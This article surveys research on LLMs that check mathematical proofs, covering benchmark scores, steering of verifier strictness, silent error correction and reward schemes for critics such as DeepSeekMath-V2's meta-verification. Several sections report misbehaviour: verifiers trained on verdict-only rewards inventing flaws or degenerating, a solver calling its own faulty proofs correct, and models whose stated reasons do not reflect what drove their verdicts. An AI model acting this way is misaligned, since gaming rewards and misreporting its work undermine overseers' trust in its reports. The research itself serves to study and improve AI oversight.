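Pandit and colleagues tested 23 LLMs and found that those better at solving hard problems were generally better at catching errors. They suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of solving ability before it can find mistakes at all.

Better solvers make mistakes that are harder to find. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini was worse at finding its own mistakes than the other models'. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's.

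Pandit and colleagues then asked whether verifying is easier than solving. They had a model solve each problem and then check its own solution. On nearly every problem, the model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. They conclude that a verifier may not have to be as strong as the solver it checks.

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. A verifier that accepts every step is right about all the correct steps and wrong about the rest, so the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share that are correct, even though it has checked nothing. A model does better than this if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did so, although it missed 56% of the wrong steps across the whole test. The result does show that when these models flagged a step in their own work, they were right more often than wrong,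 unlike GPT-4 in the graph-colouring puzzles.

Newer evidence distinguishes more clearly between writing proofs and judging them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on writing proofs for 31 problems at doctoral qualifying exam level and on judging other models' proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between proof-writing skill and balanced F1 as a verifier was only 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49).

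GPT-5.5, the best solver in that study, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the full verification test. In 94 cases it was too strict, for instance treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

The grading rule partly determines whether such a rejection is a false alarm. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They object to first-error labels because the first mistake in a proof may be trivial and the fatal one may come later. Hard2Verify's annotators had to record every error, "no matter how minor", so they might have agreed with some of GPT-5.5's objections.

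### Scores in 2026

The best 2026 scores on Hard2Verify are no higher than GPT-5's in 2025. Wang and colleagues repeated the original test with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and got a balanced F1 of 85.3 on all steps, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The individual open models scored from about 50 to 69. Models released in autumn 2026 may do better.

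Gemini 3.1 Pro may have scored lower than Gemini 2.5, which scored 83.1 with the original prompt, because the prompt changed. Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the verifier to leave out any criticism that isn't specific enough, which probably makes it miss more errors. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120B scored between 65 and 69, down from 74.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored about 11 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 had with the original prompt, so there has been some progress among models below the top scorers.

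Kong and colleagues' verification test is harder. It has 888 model-written proofs from university mathematics, and the verifiers tested include models from mid-2026. Kong and colleagues first scored only the verdict, then gave credit only if the verifier's reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis. Another model compared the reasons with that analysis, and its judgements matched human ones 96.7% of the time. The first three columns of figures below cover the verdict alone.

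| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons (%) | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
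| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

These scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a model had given conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best proof writers in the same study, accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, so accepting bad proofs is clearly not limited to old or small models.

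The errors GPT-5.5 missed resemble those in Hard2Verify. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 missed these structural errors even though it rarely made them itself, with only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs failing for that reason.

When GPT-5.5 rejected an invalid proof, its reasons failed to match the experts' analysis about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed far more errors than GPT-5.5, but its reasons for rejecting invalid proofs differed from the experts' only about 8% of the time.

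## Inside a verifier: how a verdict can come before its reasons

A verifier that rejects a bad proof for the wrong reasons may have reached its verdict before generating the reasons. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in May 2026 on small open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change.

They first read mistakes that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had made on ProcessBench, the older test of finding the first error. In the problem where (x − 16 + 100) − 25 should equal x + 59, the verifier reached the solution's false total by treating −16 + 100 as 69. It wrote "x + 69 − 25 = x + 44" and added "No error." In another case, it repeated an expansion that ended in a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0, where the middle term should have been −197a².

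In its false alarms, the verifier treated matters of style as errors. It objected to which side of a rectangle counted as its length. It also rejected a step that squared 2.8284, a rounded value of √8, and got 8. It accepted 8 as correct but labeled the rounding an error in "reasoning and precision."

In all four cases the written check looks like a defence of a verdict the model already favoured. Four chosen examples can't show how common this is, but they led Zhou and colleagues to propose that Qwen3-8B already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes anything about that step. The model usually writes one paragraph about each step of a solution, so the leaning would be present at the paragraph break just before. It would be part of the model's *internal state*, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text and passes to the next layer.

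### Pushing a verifier towards strictness

The test had five steps:

1. Qwen3-8B judged each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times, with some randomness. Zhou and colleagues kept the solutions on which it had given both verdicts, accepting everything at least once and naming the true first error at least once.
2. In both kinds of judgement, they found the paragraph about the faulty step and recorded the internal state at the break just before it.
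3. They averaged the states that came before true rejections and subtracted the average of those that came before false acceptances. The result is a *strictness direction*, d.
4. While the model judged new solutions, they added a multiple of d to its state at every paragraph break.
5. They counted how many verdicts changed.

If h is the state at a break and α is the strength of the push, the new state is

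h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rescaling turns the state towards d without making it larger. Because every faulty solution in the comparison had received both verdicts, d should reflect the model's leaning more than the difficulty of the step. A leniency direction came from 500 correct solutions in the same way, as the difference between true acceptances and false rejections.

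On the competition problems in ProcessBench, the strictness direction cut missed errors by up to 33.3%, and the leniency direction cut false alarms by up to 56.5%. These are the best results from about 45 combinations of layer and strength, so the typical effect was smaller. The effect grew smoothly with strength and was largest around layer 22 of 36.

The push also changed what the model wrote. In the problem with the wrong total, it now wrote that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69, and gave x + 59. The strictness direction contains nothing about this particular sum, so the model could already do the arithmetic but had not done it.

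This is good evidence that the verifier leans toward a verdict before it writes its assessment, and that this leaning affects what it writes. It is weaker evidence that the verdict comes before any checking, because the verifier has already read the whole solution and may have checked some of it while reading. The leaning is also not a final decision, since the same solution could get either verdict in different runs.

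Pushing every judgement towards strictness made the verifier catch more errors but also reject more correct solutions, and the leniency direction had the opposite effect. A prompt can cause the same trade-off. When Zhou and colleagues told the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to recalculate and be "as critical as possible", it located the first error in 22.2% of flawed grade-school solutions, up from 17.9%, but accepted only 76.7% of the correct ones, down from 96.4%.

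### Choosing when to push

VerifySteer, Zhou and colleagues' selective method, is designed to avoid this drawback by choosing a push for each solution. Before the verifier writes anything, a small extra network called a *probe* uses the verifier's internal state to estimate the chance that the solution is correct. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, VerifySteer pushes the verifier towards strictness if the estimate is 0.5 or less and towards leniency if it is 0.7 or more. It applies no push for estimates between those values.

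It also checks the state at each paragraph break and pushes it in the chosen direction only if it doesn't already point far enough that way. Unnecessary pushes can make the verifier name the wrong step.

The table compares VerifySteer with a single judgement and with a majority vote. The vote used four judgements on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify, the set of Olympiad proofs. F1 is the balanced F1 score for finding the first error, out of 100. Compute is the estimated number of operations per solution, in trillions. FARE-20B is gpt-oss-20B with extra training as a judge.

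| Test and verifier | Single: F1 | Single: compute | Vote: F1 | Vote: compute | VerifySteer: F1 | VerifySteer: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, Qwen3-1.7B | 25.1 | 3.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 29.7 | 3.5 |
| ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B | 69.9 | 21.3 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 72.3 | 21.2 |
| Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 29.1 | 69.6 | 31.2 | 545.2 | 33.4 | 77.7 |
| Hard2Verify, FARE-20B | 41.5 | 7.7 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 9.9 |

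With Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer matched the vote on ProcessBench using a quarter of the compute, and beat it on Hard2Verify using about a sixth or a seventh. Qwen3-8B with VerifySteer also did slightly better than the unsteered Qwen3-14B on both tests.

FARE-20B gains the most, but the gain comes from few solutions. Its percentages are consistent with steering raising the number of first errors found from 45 to 59, out of 158 flawed solutions, and the number of flawless solutions accepted from 32 to 34, out of 42. Even after steering, the verifier failed to locate the first error in more than three out of five flawed solutions. The eight-way vote accepted more correct solutions than a single judgement but found no more errors, as one would expect if voting reinforces a verifier's usual tendency.

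Some of the gains are probably a little inflated. Zhou and colleagues chose the layers partly by results on ProcessBench's own grade-school problems, and for Qwen3-8B they set the strength of the push separately for easier and harder parts of the test. They call the approach training-free because the verifier stays unchanged, but they trained the probe on thousands of labelled solutions. The probe is in effect a small verifier, and part of the improvement may come from its predictions. The compute figures also leave out the preparation of the probe and the directions.

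The scores cover only the step the verifier names, not the reasons it gives for choosing that step. The same gap arises when training rewards only the verdict.

### Errors that models correct without mentioning them

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a related direction in four open reasoning models that check their own reasoning. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote the start of a solution, including a wrong sum, and each model had to continue it as if it were its own reasoning.

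In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text claimed that 3 + 4 = 6. The largest model used this to calculate that Janet had 10 eggs left to sell for $20, but in its final answer it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and that she makes $18, without mentioning the mistake.

The three DeepSeek models recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered silently on 20.1% and openly corrected the error on 42.7%.

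Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested two other explanations. Memorized answers can't be the main cause, because recovery remained common after GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers. The models also didn't need to solve the problem again from the question, because the DeepSeek models still recovered on 41% to 67% of GSM8K problems when the question was hidden.

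A simpler explanation is also possible. The faulty reasoning still contains 3 and 4, so a model can add them correctly the second time without noticing that the first sum was wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in a similar way and concluded that models often bypass their written reasoning on easy arithmetic.

Silent recovery was also rare when the errors were the model's own. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of ordinary GSM8K problems, and its final answer corrected the error in only about one in nine of those cases. Tsui's experiments had shown a similar gap between inserted and natural errors.

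Phan and colleagues found a critique direction by taking the difference between the average internal states of two groups of runs that reached the right answer, one with an inserted error and one without. This difference could reflect just the presence of faulty text. To check, they applied a classifier trained on the same two groups to runs in which the final answer stayed wrong. It labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries. They treat this as close to guessing, but a classifier that responded only to recovery should have labelled almost none of them that way. The direction therefore probably reflects both correction and the presence of corrupted text.

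Even so, adding the push raised accuracy on ProcessBench solutions with errors by about 5 points and overall accuracy by about 2 points. In one example, Tom pays $48 for a $4 CD and some headphones, and a solution correctly says that the price of the headphones would have bought 11 more CDs. Qwen3-4B rejected this solution at first but accepted it after the push. On ProcessBench as a whole, however, the push made Qwen3-4B reject slightly more correct solutions. Phan and colleagues suspect that it forces the model to revise sound work.

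The effect on ordinary problem solving was small. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose in seven cases, stayed the same in seven and fell in two. On two years of AIME competition problems, the four models together solved four more problems in 240 attempts. Two of those four came from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, where its score rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, the largest gain in any of the 16 cases. Qwen3-4B's 5.2-point gain on GSM8K is hard to interpret because it started from 57.7%, while the same model got about 96% on GSM8K elsewhere in the study.

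### How much the written reasons matter

Other studies find verdicts that don't come from the stated reasons. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, and answers labelled as an expert's over those of unknown origin. Their explanations didn't mention the labels that had changed their verdicts.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found a close parallel in decisions about whether to use a software tool. A probe could usually predict the decisions of two small reasoning models before they wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the models towards the opposite decision, the reasoning often changed to fit. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it couldn't. After the push, it gave reasons why setting the volume to 100 was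 the right action. An invented flaw may arise in much the same way, as a fluent reason for a verdict that had another cause.

Written reasoning seems to influence the answer more on harder questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are much larger than Zhou and colleagues' verifiers. On general exam questions, probes could often read the final answer near the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the models wrote. Jia and Mu found that a changed number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Neither study tested verifiers, but checking an Olympiad proof is surely closer to the harder tasks, so it would be wrong to assume that written critiques never affect the verdict.

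Steering is also limited evidence of how a model normally decides. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two cases where a push changed a model's answers. The pushes were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change in internal state, and pushes of natural size had little effect. This objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues, whose pushes were at most three times the average difference between the model's internal states when it rejects and when it accepts.

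A tendency that researchers can detect in a model may still be hard to change. Jia and Mu could predict whether a model would follow a faulty step, but steering it along one direction almost never changed what it did, and steering along eight changed at most 14 of 57 cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers one reason such methods fail. They rely on an average of individual differences, which works poorly when those differences point in different directions.

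Zhou and colleagues steered verifiers with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and the best of these scored well below GPT-5 on Hard2Verify. It is still unknown whether leading verifiers have a similar strictness direction, and finding out would require access to their internal states.

Stricter checking can make a verifier redo a sum it skipped, but it doesn't help the verifier detect the misuse of a theorem it hasn't learned. Phan and colleagues think that missing knowledge explains the small gains on AIME. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that judges' internal states have the same limit. On one benchmark, probes of those states picked the better answer 90.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the judges' own verdicts. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively right answers, the probes reached only 54.8%, compared with 51.6% for the verdicts.

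## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a critic not to invent flaws

A verifier rewarded only for its verdict can learn to give bad reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into this problem while building a model that writes and checks Olympiad proofs.

Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier earned

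score reward = 1 − |predicted score − true score|

for each proof, provided that its response had the required format.

The listed flaws have no effect on this reward. For example, a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n might factor the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), note that at least one of these numbers is even, and conclude that the product is divisible by 6. This leaves out the fact that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. If the experts give the proof 0.5, a critique that names this gap but treats it as fatal, with a score of 0, earns a reward of 0.5. A critique that wrongly says the factoring is incorrect but gives a score of 0.5 earns the full reward of 1.

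Other verifiers also often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. For the models that Kong and colleagues tested, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons were also right.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a cruder form of the problem in *ProofVerifier*. They rewarded the model for a correct yes-or-no verdict, which a random guess gets right about half the time. Some of the rewarded responses contained loops, repeated phrases or a verdict with hardly any argument, and training made such text more common. In the runs that collapsed, the output often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps of the first signs. They then added a second model that cancels the reward for garbled text. This second model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent invented flaw can still earn the full reward. The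 finished 32-billion-parameter verifier judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training, but this figure doesn't measure whether its reasons were sound.

### Rating the critique as well as the score

DeepSeek's remedy is *meta-verification*, a second check that asks whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify its score. The training had four steps:

1. DeepSeek trained a first verifier with the score reward.
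2. Mathematicians rated the quality of its critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings from the problem, the proof and the critique.
4. It trained the verifier again, this time with the reward

format × score reward × critique quality,

where the meta-verifier supplies the last factor.

A critique gets a quality rating of 0 if every flaw it names is false and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the flaws are real but its score for the proof doesn't match them, or if it describes something inaccurately. The table applies these rules to the proof about n³ − n, whose true score is 0.5.

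| Critique | Predicted score | Score reward | Critique quality | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing multiple of 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names it but treats it as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Names it and also calls the factoring wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only calls the factoring wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because the factors multiply, a critique that rests entirely on an invented flaw now receives no reward. But in the last row, a critique that accepts the faulty proof receives twice the reward of one that finds the gap and judges it too harshly. The meta-verifier's instructions require it to treat a critique that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward penalises missed errors. This weakness doesn't extend to proofs with a true score of 0, where a critique that finds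 no flaw receives no reward.

After this training, the average quality rating of critiques on a separate set of proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. If each critique was rated 0, 0.5 or 1, the share with some fault fell from 15–30% to 4–8%.

However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The verifier could also raise its average by leaving out doubtful secondary flaws, some of which may be real. Ratings by mathematicians would be much better evidence, but Shao and colleagues report none for this comparison.

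Kong and colleagues provide a partial check by comparing how well the verdicts of verifiers trained with two different rewards matched expert labels. When they rewarded an open model for its verdict alone, it caught 67.3% of invalid proofs and accepted 65.5% of valid ones. When they also rewarded good reasons, it caught 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the second verifier caught fewer than five more invalid proofs than the first. Their meta-verifier also compared each critique with an expert's analysis of the proof, so it could mark the critique down for overlooking an error.

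### Many critiques, several checks

As DeepSeek's solver improved, its errors became harder to find, and a single critique often missed them. Labelling enough of these proofs by hand would have taken too long, so DeepSeek automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
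3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives in any critique, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

A calculation with invented rates shows why the procedure needs both the repeated critiques and the checks. Suppose one critique catches the flaw in a faulty proof 30% of the time and names a false flaw in a correct proof 10% of the time. If the critiques are independent, at least one of eight catches the real flaw with probability

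1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94.

But the chance that at least one of the eight reports a false flaw in the correct proof is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

Repeated criticism alone would therefore reject more than half of all correct proofs. Now add a check that confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of false ones. (A majority of three independent checks would do about this well if each was right 80% of the time.) Each critique now yields a confirmed real flaw 27% of the time or a confirmed false one 1% of the time. Over eight critiques, this gives

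1 − 0.73⁸ = 0.92 for the faulty proof and 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.08 for the correct one.

Requiring two valid critiques instead of one would lower these figures to 68% and 0.3%. Most of the faulty proofs that this stricter rule misses have one valid critique, so they would go to experts or be dropped from the training data. About 8% of faulty proofs would get a score of 1 under either rule.

A majority vote would succeed only if at least five of the eight critiques caught the real flaw, which happens only about 6% of the time. This is consistent with the poor results of voting on Hard2Verify. DeepSeek's procedure also uses a majority, but only to decide whether a reported flaw is real, which is easier than finding it.

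The calculation is weak because it assumes that the critiques are independent. Suppose the verifier catches the flaw 60% of the time in half of the faulty proofs and never in the other half. Its average is still 30%, but eight critiques now catch only about 50% of the flaws instead of 94%. More critiques would hardly help, because almost all the remaining flaws are ones the verifier never catches.

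This effect can be large. The final verifier of Kong and colleagues judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight judgements are favourable. This raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the judgements had been independent and the error rates the same for every proof, the verifier would have caught nearly all invalid proofs but accepted only 19% of valid ones. The eight judgements evidently agreed most of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

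The checks can also repeat the critiques' mistakes. DeepSeek trained its final verifier both to write critiques and to check them, so a misunderstanding of a theorem could lead it to invent a flaw and then confirm it. And if every critique misses an error, the faulty proof gets a 1 and goes into the training data, from which the next verifier learns to accept that kind of error. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

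### A solver that reports its own errors

DeepSeek trained the solver with the verifier's score as its reward. The solver could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out flaws. But when the solver wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find errors.

DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The solver writes a proof and then a critique of it in the verifier's format, and earns

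format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward × critique quality).

Here the score reward compares the solver's score for its own proof with the verifier's. If a proof is fatally flawed, the solver receives nothing for calling it correct, and 0.24 for identifying a real flaw and giving a score of 0. If a proof deserves 0.5, the solver receives 0.50 for claiming it is fully correct and 0.62 for assessing it accurately. A correct proof receives at least 0.76 even if the self-assessment is worthless, so admitting an error is never rewarded more than solving the problem.

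All these scores come from the verifier. If the verifier misses an error, the solver gets the full reward for submitting a faulty proof and claiming it is correct.

Shao and colleagues tested the solver on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, with 32 separate attempts at each. In each attempt, the solver could revise its proof up to seven times using its own critiques, stopping once it gave itself a perfect score. The average score rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. The proofs that the solver rated highest also scored well above the average, so its self-ratings were informative. But DeepSeek's own verifier assigned the scores, and the experiment doesn't compare revision with the same number of fresh attempts.

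For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In each round, DeepSeek selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that reported flaws. The model then wrote a new proof from each pair, for a total of 512 per round. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem.

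| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results reached gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human entrant.

The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks. If each check independently had a 10% chance of rejecting a correct proof, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries. At 1%, it would pass 53% of the time. The verifier therefore seldom invented flaws in these proofs, although the search also favours proofs that the verifier tends to accept. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

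This is better evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because people did the grading. But it covers only 24 problems. Shao and colleagues also don't report results for a system without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much that step contributed to the success.

### Other ways to reward a critic

OpenAI had already struggled with invented flaws in code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code. Human contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered program. They trained a *reward model* to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

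The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it, but they had no such help with its other claims. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims, so this kind of reward can fail to penalize a plausible invented flaw.

They also found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but invented more too. To control this balance, they generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

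reward-model score + c × number of passages criticised.

A larger c favours longer critiques, which are more thorough but contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of c would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a human reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The critic therefore found real errors that people had missed, but about three-quarters of these complaints were wrong or not serious.

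In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, criticise each step of a solution, then check the step in another way or look for mistakes in its first critique. They merged the two critiques into one longer critique and used about 4,500 of these to train a much smaller critic.

In the data Yang and colleagues kept, the first look had wrongly rejected 738 of 23,706 correct steps and missed 565 of 4,100 wrong ones. The second look corrected all of these mistakes, but only because they discarded every solution where it disagreed with the human labels. The counts therefore describe the kind of corrections the small critic learned from and don't measure how often a second look works.

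DeepCritic then trained its critic further with a reward of 1 for identifying the first wrong step, or for correctly reporting that there was none, and 0 otherwise. The critic's average F1 score for this task over six test sets rose from 34.1 before any training to 54.1 after learning from the long critiques and 67.1 after the reward training. On 500 competition problems, a small solver given the untrained critic's feedback corrected 4 wrong answers and changed 13 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 23 and 7 when given the trained critic's feedback.

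This reward is harder to earn by luck than DeepSeek's first one, because the critic must find the right step. In the faulty pencil solution, where step 2 has the error 38 × 4 = 142, the critic would earn nothing for blaming the multiplication in step 1. But it would earn the full reward for rejecting step 2 because "the problem doesn't say that every pupil gets four pencils", even though that flaw is invented.

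Another approach rewards a critique if the solver's next answer is right, which is also how the RealCritic benchmark scores critiques. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called SCOP. The model solves a problem, criticises its solution and writes several corrections. The critique's reward is the fraction of corrections that are right, so six out of eight gives a reward of 0.75.

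In the pencil problem, the invented flaw "12 × 15 is 170" happened to lead the solver to the correct answer, so that critique would earn the full reward. A useless critique can also earn it if the solver ignores the critique and solves the problem by itself. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this by keeping a critique for training only if more than three of ten revisions were right. That removes many lucky successes, but not bad critiques of problems the solver can already solve.

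SCOP also subtracts a point for "hallucination", which it detects from the final answer. A critique loses the point if it reports a flaw in a solution with a right answer, or reports no flaw in one with a wrong answer. So a critic that correctly pointed out both errors in the chain ending in 170 − 142 = 28 would lose a point because 28 is the right answer.

In one comparison by Bao and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SCOP improved from 71.3% accuracy on its first answers to 76.6% after self-critique. The same base model, trained only to imitate example critiques, fell from 73.9% to 72.6%. SCOP's final accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the better of the two first-answer scores.

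Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding the correction can also make a critic too timid or too aggressive. They tested a small model on grade-school problems. When they rewarded every right final answer, the critic learned to leave answers alone, which protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. When they gave 1 point for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic repaired more but didn't learn to protect right answers. Under both reward schemes, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

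Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it for correctly judging whether an answer is right. The second rewards it when the corrected answer is right, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On the MATH competition problems, a small solver got 36.9% right alone, 48.6% with this critic's feedback, and 46.1% with feedback from the best competing method, which rewards only the correction. The two critics differed more in their verdicts, with 82.8% correct for Critique-RL and 69.3% for the competing method.

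The first stage alone gave 45.9% and the second alone 47.6%, so both contributed a little. But neither stage checks whether the flaw described in a critique is real. In the pencil problem, the critique that wrongly places the error in 12 × 15 is still right that the answer is wrong and leads the solver to 28, so it could earn the full reward in both stages.

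## Grading Olympiad proofs with and without a reference solution

DeepSeek's verifier received only a problem and a proof, and CritiqueLLM also worked without a known answer in its feedback experiment. Human markers at an Olympiad usually have a *reference solution* (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme that gives the points for each part. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this material helps LLMs grade proofs.

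The 48 candidate proofs began as correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025, the United States national Olympiad. For each candidate, experts picked a target mark from 0 to 7 and inserted errors meant to lower the solution to that mark. The 71 errors included 27 logical gaps and 18 misapplied theorems. Two experts then marked each candidate. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

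### Measuring agreement

The main measure was *quadratic weighted kappa*. It squares the gap between two markers on each proof, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

The chance figure comes from pairing every mark by one grader with every mark by the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points, and three other graders mark the same proofs.

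| Grader | Marks | Average squared gap | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.96 |
| Lenient | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| Full marks for everyone | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0 |

The lenient grader ranks the proofs correctly, and its ordinary correlation would be 0.997. Its kappa is much lower because it gives four points to a worthless proof.

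The two experts' agreement was 0.76. With the reference and the marking scheme, the best model result was 0.69, just below the 0.70 guideline for automated scoring in education. It came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash when Ospanov and colleagues averaged 16 of its gradings. Without the extra material, the best was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini, also averaged. DeepSeek's marks were off by 1.25 points on average, about twice the 0.62-point difference between the experts, even though its agreement score was close to theirs.

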